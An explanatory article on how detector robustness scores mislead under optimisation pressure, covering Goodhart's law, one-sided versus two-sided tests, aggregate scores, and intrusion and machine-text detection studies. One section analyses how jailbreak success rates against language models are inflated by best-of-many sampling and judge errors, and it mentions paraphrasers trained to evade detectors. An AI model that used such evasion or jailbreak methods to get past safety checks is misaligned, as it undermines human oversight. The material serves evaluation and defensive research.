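# Robustness scores for detectors as optimisation targets, and the case against a single aggregate score

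## Detectors, thresholds and robustness numbers

A detector scores each item and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Universities and employers use detectors to find machine-written text, network operators to find intrusions, and engineers to find anomalies in time series such as sensor readings. Developers of language-model applications also use them to find prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in text the model will read.

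The items a detector meets in use rarely match the ones its developers tested it on. Students put essays through a paraphraser, intruders vary their traffic, and new language models write in new ways. Researchers therefore test detectors on altered items, or on items from new sources, and summarise the results in a robustness score, which is any number that expresses how well a detector performs under altered conditions. People then buy the detector with the highest score, adjust a detector until its score improves, or train other systems to get past it. All of this can change the score without a matching change in how well the detector works. An aggregate score, which combines several conditions into one number, can hide which conditions the change came from. Much of the evidence is recent and comes from preprints by small teams.

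### Scores and thresholds

Target items are the ones a detector should flag, and benign items are the ones it should leave alone. In text detection, the targets are machine-written documents and the benign items are human-written ones. A detector gives each item a score, and by convention a higher score means "more like a target". Detectors can compute this score in many ways. One simple text detector averages the log probabilities that a language model assigns to the words in a document. Machine-written text consists largely of high-probability words, so it tends to score higher. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples.

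In an invented example, a detector's scores on benign items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on unaltered target items are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Mild alteration of the targets lowers their mean score to 2, and severe alteration lowers it to 1, without changing the standard deviation.

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 2.33. The false-positive rate, the share of benign items that score above it, is then about 1%. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of target items that score above it. For targets with mean score μ, the detection rate is Φ(μ − 2.33), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The detector therefore catches 75% of unaltered targets, 37% of mildly altered ones and 9% of severely altered ones.

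How often a flag is correct depends on these percentages and on how common machine-written text is. Suppose a hundred of a thousand essays are machine-written. The detector flags 75 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the nine hundred human essays. If all hundred machine-written essays are severely altered, it flags 9 of them and still flags 9 human essays, so a flag is right about half the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the altered essays but also wrongly flag more human ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

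Nobody knows the benign distribution exactly, so evaluators estimate the threshold from a sample. In the preprint *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on half of their unaltered human documents and measured everything on the other half. On that second half, the thresholds flagged 1.1% of human documents in one text collection and 0.9% in another, averaged over nine detectors, which is close to the intended 1%. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) aims at a false-positive rate of 5% and splits 12,871 groups of related documents into three separate sets, with 5,148 groups for tuning, 2,574 for calibration and 5,149 for testing.

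### Conditions and severity

A condition is one specified way in which test items differ from the ordinary ones. A benchmark can include many conditions. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), for example, contains over six million machine-written texts from 11 language models in 8 domains, with 11 kinds of deliberate alteration and 4 decoding strategies (rules by which a model picks its next word). There are 3,872 possible combinations of these, which makes a single score appealing.

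Severity is how strongly a condition applies. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* measures it from the items alone. It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original text into the altered one, and divides by the length of the longer text. Shill and Nandi instead use the detector's scores, dividing the change in score by the gap between the average scores of human and machine texts. On that scale, the invented detector's mild condition is a shift of one third and its severe condition is a shift of two thirds.

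Real alterations shift scores at least that far. Shill and Nandi tested synonym substitution, which replaced about a fifth of the words in a document. For the seven detectors that rely on word probabilities, the scores of machine-written texts fell by 0.74 to 1.14 of the gap. The percentages in the invented example do not carry over, because real scores do not follow neat bell curves. Binoculars, a detector that compares the outputs of two language models, had the smallest shift, 0.74. It caught 74% of the machine-written texts before the substitution and still caught 30% afterwards.

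The invented example is a one-sided test, because only the targets change. In a two-sided test, the evaluator alters both target and benign items. Tests of text detectors are usually one-sided. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explicitly follow this practice in *MGTEVAL*, a software platform for testing such detectors, and leave human texts untouched to avoid distorting them needlessly. However, human writers also run their texts through grammar checkers and reformat them, and a one-sided test does not measure how the detector handles those edited texts.

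### AUROC

Many evaluators prefer a number that does not depend on any threshold. The most common one is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen target item scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every target item above every benign item has an AUROC of 1.

For the invented detector, the difference between a random target score and a random benign score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(μ/√2). This gives 0.98 for unaltered targets, 0.92 under mild alteration and 0.76 under severe alteration. At the threshold of 2.33, the detector misses 91 of every 100 severely altered targets, although an AUROC of 0.76 might suggest that it is mediocre but usable.

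The two impressions differ because AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. The range an operator can tolerate, say up to 1%, has only a hundredth of the weight in that average. The rest covers thresholds nobody would use, such as those at which the detector would wrongly flag a tenth or half of all innocent writers.

When scores follow bell curves of equal spread, as in the invented example, a higher AUROC always goes with a higher detection rate at 1% false positives, but this does not hold for real detectors. On unaltered text, Shill and Nandi measured an AUROC of 0.874 for RADAR, a classifier whose developers trained it against a paraphraser, and 0.854 for Binoculars. At 1% false positives, however, RADAR caught 24% of machine-written texts and Binoculars caught 74%. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between LRR and Fast-DetectGPT, which had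 AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.956 but detection rates of 47% and 85%. Their test set held only about 200 texts, half of them human, so a 1% false-positive rate is a single document, and the detection rates could easily change with a new sample. The RADAR comparison used a much larger test set.

AUROC lets evaluators assess detectors without choosing an arbitrary threshold, which is why *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, uses it as the main measure. This is sensible when users will choose different thresholds or when nobody has chosen one yet. Once an operator has set a threshold, the detection rate and false-positive rate at that threshold describe what will happen to actual documents.

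### The common robustness numbers

Evaluators turn these quantities into robustness scores in several ways. D₀ is the detection rate on unaltered targets, D₁ and D₂ are the rates under mild and severe alteration, and A₁ and A₂ are the corresponding AUROCs. The threshold is 2.33 throughout.

| Robustness number | Formula | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered detection rate | D₁, D₂ | 37% | 9% |
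| Drop from unaltered | D₀ − D₁, D₀ − D₂ | 38 points | 66 points |
| Ratio to unaltered | D₁ / D₀, D₂ / D₀ | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Altered AUROC | A₁, A₂ | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Two further numbers are aggregate scores because they combine the conditions. The mean, (D₁ + D₂) / 2, is 23%, and the worst case, min(D₁, D₂), is 9%. The mean is 0.84 and the worst case is 0.76 if they are computed from AUROCs instead. The same detector can therefore have a robustness of 0.84, 0.50, 0.23 or 0.09, depending on the formula and the conditions. Readers need to know which formula each paper used before they compare scores across papers.

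The formulas can also rank two detectors differently for robustness. Under the synonym substitution that Shill and Nandi tested, Binoculars fell from 74% to 30% and RADAR from 24% to 16%. RADAR has the smaller drop (8 points against 44) and the better ratio (0.67 against 0.41), but Binoculars still catches nearly twice as many of the altered texts. Drop and ratio measure change from a starting point, and a detector that starts low has little room to fall. They help show which alterations hurt a given detector, but they are a poor basis for choosing which detector to run.

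Li and colleagues use a related measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of the detector's originally correct verdicts that the alteration flips. If alteration lowers every target's score by the same amount, the attack success rate equals one minus the ratio, so it is 50% and 88% for the invented detector. In real data, some targets go from missed to caught. Only the ratio counts these, so the attack success rate can differ from one minus the ratio.

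### Four uses of a robustness number

The value of a robustness number also depends on how people use it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note a convention in which a rule that assigns a number to each state of a system is a measure, and becomes a metric when someone bases decisions on it. People use robustness numbers in four ways, and three of them make the number a metric.

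A measurement made to understand a detector, rather than to choose or adjust it, is a diagnostic. For example, Shill and Nandi ran nine existing detectors on altered texts to learn which alterations defeat which kind of detector, and they did not tune any of the detectors to the results.

A university that buys the top detector in a table of 26 has used the score as a selection criterion, even if the researchers who compiled the table meant only to describe the detectors. Because each score contains some error, the highest of the 26 tends to be too high.

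An operator may also use robustness results to set the threshold, for instance by choosing the value that gives the best detection rate on paraphrased text. Some evaluators choose a new threshold for every condition, so the figures for different conditions in effect describe different detectors. Others use a frozen threshold, which they fix before the robustness tests and leave unchanged during them. Li and colleagues, for example, set the threshold during training or calibration and use it for both unaltered and altered texts.

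Finally, a developer can train a system, such as a paraphraser, to evade the detector by rewarding it for every text that scores low. Shill and Nandi cite work by Ranganath and Ramesh in which a paraphraser trained this way reduced the average detection rate to 0.1%, at a 1% false positive rate. No one could have predicted that result from the detection rates measured earlier with an ordinary paraphraser.

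In each of the last three uses, someone searches for a favourable value and stops when they find one, so the value reflects the search as well as the detector. The use of a figure can also change over time, since one team may publish it as a diagnostic and the next may use it to select a detector. Evaluators therefore sometimes keep a held-out condition that plays no part in building, selecting or adjusting the detector. The condition is no longer held out once anyone uses it to choose a detector.

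### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by managing the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure money, and each bank chose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown seemed worst for the measure the bank had chosen as its target. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, saying that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

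Goodhart meant this as a joke. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, reposted online in 2018, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The entry also describes two ways the collapse happens. The people being controlled change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to claim success, may adjust their own behaviour or ignore manipulation they notice. The best-known wording comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

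Machine learning is an unusually direct case of Goodhart's law. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function, so in deep learning a measure is by definition the target, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. Optimising a measure does not always make it worthless. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds in a simple model that the damage is slight when the measure's errors follow a bell curve but can be severe when extreme errors are common.

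Manheim and Garrabrant made Goodhart's law more precise. They distinguish the goal, which the decision maker cares about but cannot observe directly, from the proxy, which stands in for it. For a detector, the goal is good performance on the items it will be used on, and the proxy is the robustness score. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse. The effect has four variants.

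- **Regressional.** Selection for a high proxy also selects for the error in it. If twenty detectors are about equally good, the one that comes first on a few hundred test texts owes its place largely to a lucky draw of texts.
- **Extremal.** At extreme values of the proxy the relationship that held in the ordinary range may no longer hold. A small drop in detection under paraphrase is usually a good sign, but the smallest possible drop belongs to a detector that catches nothing in the first place.
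- **Causal.** Someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not reach the goal. A developer who strips out exactly the invisible characters that a benchmark inserts will raise the score on that benchmark and leave the detector just as weak against paraphrase.
- **Adversarial.** Another party with different aims exploits the proxy. A company that sells rewriting software learns which detector universities have chosen for its high score, and tunes the software until its output passes.

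The adversarial variant is closest to Goodhart's own case, in which people reacted to a policy. The regressional variant can arise without any reaction, when someone makes a choice based on a noisy measurement, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable wherever a proxy is inexact. The variants often occur together. For example, a buyer may choose the detector with the highest benchmark score when that score partly reflects a lucky sample of texts and a fix the developer made only for that benchmark. Some months later, rewriting software may be tuned to evade the detector.

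## How a robustness score can rise while the detector gets worse

A robustness score can mislead before anyone has selected a detector by it or trained anything against it. Even the score for a single condition can rise for reasons unrelated to catching more targets. The simplest is that the evaluator altered only the targets.

### Altering only the targets

In the invented example, benign items have a mean score of 0, unaltered targets have a mean of 3, and the threshold is 2.33. Suppose an edit, such as a change of formatting, adds 2 to the score of every document, benign or target. The altered targets then average 5. In a one-sided test, the evaluator compares them with unaltered benign items, so AUROC rises from Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 to Φ(5/√2), which is nearly 1.00. The detection rate also rises, from 75% to 99.6%, so the edit seems to help the detector.

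The detector is no better at telling the two classes apart, because the edit also raises the scores of benign items by 2. The means are still 3 apart, and an evaluator who alters both classes finds the same AUROC as before, 0.98. But the threshold has not moved, so 37% of the altered benign items now score above it instead of 1%. If all thousand essays from the earlier example go through this edit, the detector flags practically all of the hundred machine-written ones and about 334 of the nine hundred human ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from about nine in ten to less than one in four.

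Two-sided AUROC does not reveal this damage either, because it does not depend on where the threshold is set. To find the problem, the evaluator has to measure the false-positive rate on altered benign items at the threshold the operator uses.

An edit that subtracts 2 from every score has the opposite effect. One-sided AUROC falls to 0.76 although two-sided AUROC is still 0.98, so the one-sided figure overstates how much the classes now overlap. The detector produces almost no false positives, but it catches only 9% of the altered targets. One-sided AUROC can therefore err in either direction, and it makes the detector look too good when the edit raises scores.

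### Nine text detectors under a two-sided test

Shill and Nandi measured how often this happens with real detectors. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, and the same numbers from DetectRL, a benchmark with different subjects, language models and alterations. They applied eleven alterations to the RAID documents and seven to the DetectRL documents, altering human and machine text alike. With nine detectors, this gave 162 detector-alteration pairs.

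For each pair they calculated AUROC in two ways. S stands for the detector's score, H and M for the unaltered human and machine documents, and Hₐ and Mₐ for the same documents after alteration a:

AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

AUROC₁ is the usual one-sided figure and AUROC₂ is the two-sided one. They differ only in whether the human documents are altered.

Of the 162 pairs, 39 improved under alteration on the one-sided measure, 31 of them by a statistically significant amount. On the two-sided measure, none improved significantly and 93 got significantly worse.

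For example, inserting invisible characters raised the one-sided AUROC of a simple detector that averages log probabilities from 0.752 to 0.996 on RAID, an almost perfect score. Its two-sided AUROC was 0.576, little better than guessing. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, it flagged 98% of altered human documents (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%). On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 altered human documents.

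The edit had this effect because it raised the scores of human documents more than those of machine documents. Shill and Nandi report that human scores rose by 2.3 times the original gap between the classes and machine scores by 1.4 times, leaving a tenth of the gap. In the invented example, where the gap is 3, these shifts would put the benign mean at 6.9 and the target mean at 7.2. One-sided AUROC would be practically 1, while two-sided AUROC would be Φ(0.3/√2) = 0.58.

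Binoculars, one of the better detectors on unaltered text, had the same weakness. It flagged 886 of the 1,440 human documents with invisible characters, at a threshold that flagged 6 of 720 unaltered ones. Improving a detector's performance on unaltered text can make this weakness worse. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human documents when it used a small language model. With the larger models its developers recommend, it did better on unaltered text but flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents.

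One objection is that this alteration is extreme and easy to undo. It left no measurable similarity between the character sequences of the original and altered documents, which is far more than a writer would do by accident. When Shill and Nandi removed the characters before scoring, the log-probability detector's false-positive rate fell from 98% back to 1%, so an operator who cleans incoming text need not worry about this edit.

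However, the pattern also appears with changes that no such cleaning can reverse. Back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) raised RADAR's one-sided AUROC on DetectRL from 0.921 to 0.956. The two-sided AUROC was 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the back-translated human documents. People who write using translation software could plausibly produce similar text. Shortening documents had a similar effect. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. An evaluator who shortened only the machine documents would conclude that RADAR works best on short texts.

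Paraphrasing produced another kind of misleading gain in robustness scores. On RAID, a standard paraphrasing model raised one-sided AUROC for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught fewer machine documents at a fixed threshold, which is what an operator would use. The AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%, and the share of human documents it flagged rose to 14% after paraphrasing.

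Shill and Nandi partly attribute this to the paraphraser making machine documents' scores more alike. To see how this works in the invented example, suppose paraphrasing lowers the targets' mean score from 3 to 2.4 and their standard deviation from 1 to 0.3. AUROC rises from 0.983 to Φ(2.4/√(1 + 0.3²)) = 0.989, because very few targets now score as low as a typical benign item. The detection rate falls from 75% to Φ((2.4 − 2.33)/0.3) = 59%, because many targets that used to clear the threshold now fall just short of it. Paraphrasing does not always have this effect, since on DetectRL the same paraphraser raised the detection rates of five detectors.

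The study is a preprint by two people, and its texts are all in English and from 2024. The central result holds on both benchmarks, and the argument behind it is simple enough to check by hand. The practical harm depends on how often innocent writers make such edits, which the study does not show. In the invented example, if only a tenth of the 900 human essays went through the edit that adds 2, the number wrongly flagged would rise from 9 to about 41.

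Altering only the human documents does not solve the problem. Shill and Nandi point out that DetectRL did this and compared the results with unaltered machine text. DetectRL also chose a new threshold for each condition, which hides any change in the false-positive rate.

### Altered attacks and new attacks

A two-sided test measures performance on the alterations it includes, but operators often want to know whether an intrusion detector will catch zero-day attacks, which are kinds of attack that nobody has seen before. Labelled examples of these are scarce by definition, so some researchers use modified versions of known attacks instead.

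Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested whether that substitution works. Zaro originally planned to use modified attacks as a zero-day test set, and added some genuinely unfamiliar attacks only to check that the modified ones behaved like them. They did not, and the mismatch became the subject of the preprint.

The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic. Each item is a flow, which summarises one exchange between two machines in 82 numbers, such as duration and packet sizes. The attacks fall into six families: denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnets and web attacks. Zaro trained four detectors on these flows. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Zaro set each detector's threshold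 to give a 1% false-positive rate on separate benign flows, and repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds.

To measure robustness, Zaro took known attacks and changed the 42 features an attacker could influence, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. Zaro ran several search procedures to look for changes that would lower the detector's score, and used the lowest detection rate any of them achieved as the robustness score. To measure performance on new attacks, Zaro removed each of the six attack families from the training data in turn, retrained the detector, tested it on the removed family, and averaged the six results.

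| Detector | Modified known attacks | Unseen attack families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 points |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 59.5 points |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65.0 points |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 71.8 points |

The gap probably exists because a modified flow stays close to the attack it came from, while a new family can look entirely different. The results for individual families fit this explanation. All four detectors caught nearly every distributed denial-of-service flow without training on that family, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data. When password guessing was left out of training, the random forest caught 57% of it, and none of the other three detectors caught more than about 4%.

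Zaro also checked whether the modifications were too weak. For the two tree-based detectors, an exact search showed that at least 99.8% of the sampled attack flows could not escape detection through any modification within the allowed range, so these detectors are robust to that condition. The neural networks' scores come from less thorough searches and may be too high. When Zaro allowed much larger modifications, the convolutional network's detection rate fell to 19%, which is below its average for unseen families. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how large a modification the evaluator allows, although it hardly changed for the tree-based detectors.

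A robustness score that is too high could still be useful if it ranked detectors correctly. In this experiment it did so only roughly. Both measures place the tree-based detectors above the neural networks, but their rankings differ within each group. XGBoost ties with the random forest on modified attacks but catches about half as many unseen ones. The transformer beats the convolutional network on modified attacks but does slightly worse on unseen ones. The rank correlation is 0.60, which could easily arise by chance with only four detectors (p = 0.21).

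The figures for unseen families also vary widely between random seeds. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. Some test sets are also small, with 221 botnet flows and 32 web attacks per seed. Averages over the six families vary less, but they depend on how the families are weighted. Weighting each family by its number of test flows shrinks the gaps to between 14.5 and 57.5 points.

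Most of the unseen families may be hard to catch at a 1% false-positive rate. Two detectors that Zaro trained only on benign traffic caught, on average, 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks from these families. That difficulty would explain the low detection rates, but it would not make the robustness score a better estimate of them. AUROC also hides the difficulty, since XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them.

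Zaro also tested three of the four detectors on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three seeds. The random forest caught 99.8% of modified attacks and 83.3% of unseen ones, XGBoost caught 99.1% and 71.0%, and the convolutional network caught 96.3% and 28.5%. The gap appeared every time, but XGBoost's was less than half as large as on the first dataset. Detectors seem to catch modified attacks more often than unseen ones on data of this kind, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the dataset.

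This is the work of a single author, and it has other limits. Zaro modified the numbers that describe a flow, and it is uncertain whether real traffic could produce all the modified flows. Most of them broke simple arithmetical relations that hold for real flows, such as the one between total bytes, duration and bytes per second, but the gaps barely changed when Zaro enforced these relations. An attack family left out of training only approximates a zero-day attack, because it comes from the same network as the training data. Zaro also did not test whether training a detector on modified attacks would help it catch unseen ones, which developers assume when they train for robustness in the hope of catching new attacks.

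Text detectors face a similar problem when a new language model appears. Shill and Nandi found that, for eight of the nine detectors they tested, changing the model that wrote the text affected performance more than the worst alteration to the text did. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on unaltered text from ChatGPT and 0.430 on unaltered text from MPT, an older open model, whereas the worst alteration lowered its AUROC by 0.181. A buyer who looked only at performance on altered text would miss the larger weakness.

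### What counts as a successful attack

Robustness scores from different studies may also share a name but measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is common in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. Researchers in this area usually report an attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. This is an inverted robustness score, since a lower rate suggests a safer system.

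Chouldechova and colleagues treat each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's requests and resources and on what counts as success. Two rates support a conclusion about relative safety if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its own probability accurately. The researchers liken failing the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

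In one of their example studies, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established method on 31%, against the same language model. The established method had produced one response per request. The new one had produced 392, and its developers had used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A method that works 1% of the time on a single try would therefore have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

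When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal numbers of tries, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the success rate over 49 tries varied much more. This can happen because the single-try rate is an average over requests, and doesn't show how success is distributed among them. Suppose ten requests have an average single-try success rate of 20%. If two always succeed and the other eight never do, the rate over 49 tries is still 20%. If each has a 20% chance on every try, the rate over 49 tries is almost 100%. One try per request gives 20% on average in both cases, so an evaluator who makes only one can't tell them apart.

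Counting the best of many tries is legitimate because a persistent attacker can keep trying, but it is a mistake to compare the result with a rate based on one try. Suppose each rewrite of a machine-written essay has an independent 10% chance of getting past a text detector. The detection rate is 90% if the test uses one rewrite per essay, but 12% if it uses twenty and counts the essay as missed when any of them gets through.

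A test can also contain the wrong items. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts that another team had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. Between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the language model. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that compliance would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Many of them asked whether the model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do it. A high success rate in this category is therefore weak evidence about safety.

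Detector benchmarks can contain similar errors. Shill and Nandi found that in one of DetectRL's prepared evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 documents labelled "human" were machine-written. On that set, a perfect detector would appear to flag a third of the human documents as machine-written. Its AUROC would be only about 0.83, because it would rank a correctly labelled machine document above a mislabelled one no more than half the time. Shill and Nandi avoided the problem by going back to the original documents.

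Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and in jailbreak research this is usually a program, often another language model. Such a judge is itself a detector, with its own detection rate t and false-positive rate f. If the true share of successful attacks is α, the measured rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems. Attacks succeed half the time against each (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46, so the second system looks safer, only because the judge makes different mistakes on each. On the first system, it recognises 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%.

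The choice of judge can change which system looks more robust. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT. Using the same judge for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors can vary with a system's style or the length of its answers.

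The jailbreak experiments use old models, but the formulas apply to any model. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to attacking a system to find examples of failure, since one real example shows that the failure is possible. Errors by the judge matter less for most text detectors, because evaluators normally know who wrote each document, but they matter more for prompt injection when the evaluator has to decide whether a model followed the hidden instruction.

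### Choosing among equivalent versions

Even when the definition of success is agreed, whoever supplies the test items can often choose among several versions of each one. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse this problem for safety audits of online platforms. A regulator might run a detector over the posts a platform recommends and require the average harmfulness score to stay below a limit. The platform could then meet the limit by recommending versions of harmful posts that score low.

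In their model, the auditor sorts posts into classes of versions that mean the same, such as paraphrases of one hateful statement. The detector gives each version v a score m(v) between 0 and 1, and the platform devotes a share x_v of its recommendations to that version. The audit metric is the average score:

M(x) = Σ x_v m(v).

Burnat and Davidson call the metric manipulation invariant if it depends only on how much exposure each class receives and not on which versions the platform shows. They prove that it lacks this property whenever two versions in the same class have different scores. If a platform switches from showing only the higher-scoring version v₁ to showing only v₂, the metric falls from m(v₁) to m(v₂), although people see as much of that class as before. Real detectors rarely give identical scores to every paraphrase, so the condition for manipulation will nearly always hold.

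Their remedy is to give every version in a class the highest score that any of them receives, so the platform gains nothing by switching versions. This is the lowest score that all versions in a class can share without lowering any version's original score.

The remedy also guarantees that harmful posts make up at most M/α of all recommendations, where M is the repaired metric. This holds if every harmful class contains at least one version with a score of α or more, and the auditor has sorted and labelled the classes correctly. With α = 0.85 and a limit of 0.20 on M, the maximum is 23.5%. The guarantee becomes useless if the detector gives a low score to every version of some harmful statement. With α = 0.05, for example, the maximum is 400%.

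In 500 randomly generated catalogues of posts, a platform that maximised engagement under the ordinary metric recommended only harmful posts and passed the audit. Under the repaired metric, harmful posts made up 11.6% of its recommendations on average. These figures depend heavily on the set-up, because Burnat and Davidson gave every harmful post a version with a low score and slightly higher engagement. They did not test a real platform, but the proof does not depend on the simulation.

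Burnat and Davidson's reasoning also applies to robustness scores, though they do not discuss them. A condition such as "paraphrase" covers many versions of each target, and whoever runs the test chooses among them. In the invented example, the mild and the severe alteration could both be paraphrases. For the same detector, a vendor who uses the mild one can report a detection rate of 37%, while a critic who uses the severe one will report 9%, and both results will be accurate.

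Here the cautious choice is the lowest score, so the corresponding remedy works in the opposite direction. The evaluator lists the versions of each target that count as equivalent, and counts the target as caught only if the detector catches all of them. The vendor and the critic then get the same figure from the same list. Adding versions to the list can lower that figure but never raise it, so results from two studies are still comparable only if both used the same list.

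## What is lost when many test conditions become one score

A detector that does well in one condition may do badly in another, so evaluators who want a ranking often combine the results into an aggregate score. How they combine them can decide which detector comes first, and it determines which improvements are worth a developer's time.

### The weighted mean

The most familiar rule is the weighted mean. If Dᵢ is the detection rate in condition i and wᵢ is the weight of that condition, with weights that sum to 1, the score is

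R = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₙDₙ.

One extra point of detection in condition i raises R by wᵢ points, whether the detector was catching 20% or 95% there before. If that point takes cᵢ days of work, a developer raises R fastest by working on the condition with the largest wᵢ/cᵢ. With equal weights, this is the condition where a point takes the least time to gain. Stripping invisible characters from incoming text takes a few lines of code, while catching more paraphrased text may take months of research, yet a point gained in either condition adds the same amount to R. A developer can even raise R while making the detector worse in one condition, if the weighted gains elsewhere are larger.

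Two detectors, X and Y, might have the same false-positive rate. X catches 80% of targets in each of four conditions, while Y catches 99% in three of them and 35% in the fourth. If the conditions are weighted equally, Y scores higher, with an average of 83% to X's 80%. But if the fourth condition is a particular paraphraser, a student who learns of Y's weakness can run every essay through that paraphraser. Y will then catch 35% of those essays, while X will still catch 80%.

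Y is the better detector for some operators. If a share q of the altered targets comes from the fourth condition, Y catches (99 − 64q)% of them overall, which is more than 80% as long as q is below about 0.30. Using the equal-weighted mean assumes a share of 0.25, which may be fair when the alterations are accidents, such as sensor noise, that do not depend on which detector is running, but is a poor assumption when people choose the alteration to get past the detector.

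An equally weighted mean also depends on how the evaluator divides up the conditions. Suppose the evaluator splits the fourth condition into two, one for each of two similar paraphrasers, and Y catches 35% in both. Y's mean falls from 83% to 73%, and X now has the higher mean, although neither detector has changed.

### Minimum, worst few and product

The other common rules give more influence to the weak conditions, and all of them put X first.

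| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four conditions | 80% | 83% |
| Mean of the worst three | 80% | 78% |
| Mean of the worst two | 80% | 67% |
| Minimum | 80% | 35% |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The minimum is a suitable score when an opponent can choose the condition. A developer can raise it only by improving the detector in whichever condition is currently worst. It hides the results in the other conditions, so a detector that catches 35% in all four has the same minimum as Y. It also depends heavily on which conditions the evaluator included. Without the fourth condition, Y's minimum would be 99%. Adding conditions can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a thorough evaluator will tend to report a lower figure than a careless one, and a vendor can improve the figure by dropping the hardest condition.

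Noise affects the minimum more than the mean, because the minimum uses the test items from only one condition. With 100 targets per condition, each of X's four detection rates has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, while their mean has a standard error of 2 points. The minimum is also biased downwards, because chance will push some of X's measured rates below 80% and the evaluator reports the lowest. That rate will be about 76% on average, and would be about 72% with twenty equally hard conditions.

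Even the true minimum can overstate how well a detector withstands someone who tries several alterations on the same item. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports a jailbreak test in which the best of three attack templates worked on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three worked on 88%. If X's misses are independent across conditions, it will catch all four versions of a target only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If a different fifth of the targets escapes in each condition, that figure falls to 20%, below Y's 32%. The separate detection rates do not show how much the misses overlap, so no rule that uses only those rates can account for it.

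The mean of the worst k conditions is a compromise between the minimum, which it equals when k is 1, and the ordinary mean, which it equals when k covers every condition. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to check a comparison between reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the language models they were built from. On ten safety tasks, the reasoning models did worse by 2.9 on the overall mean, 6.5 on the mean of the worst five, 8.2 on the mean of the worst three and 11.3 on the single worst task. The gap nearly quadrupled between the overall mean and the single worst task.

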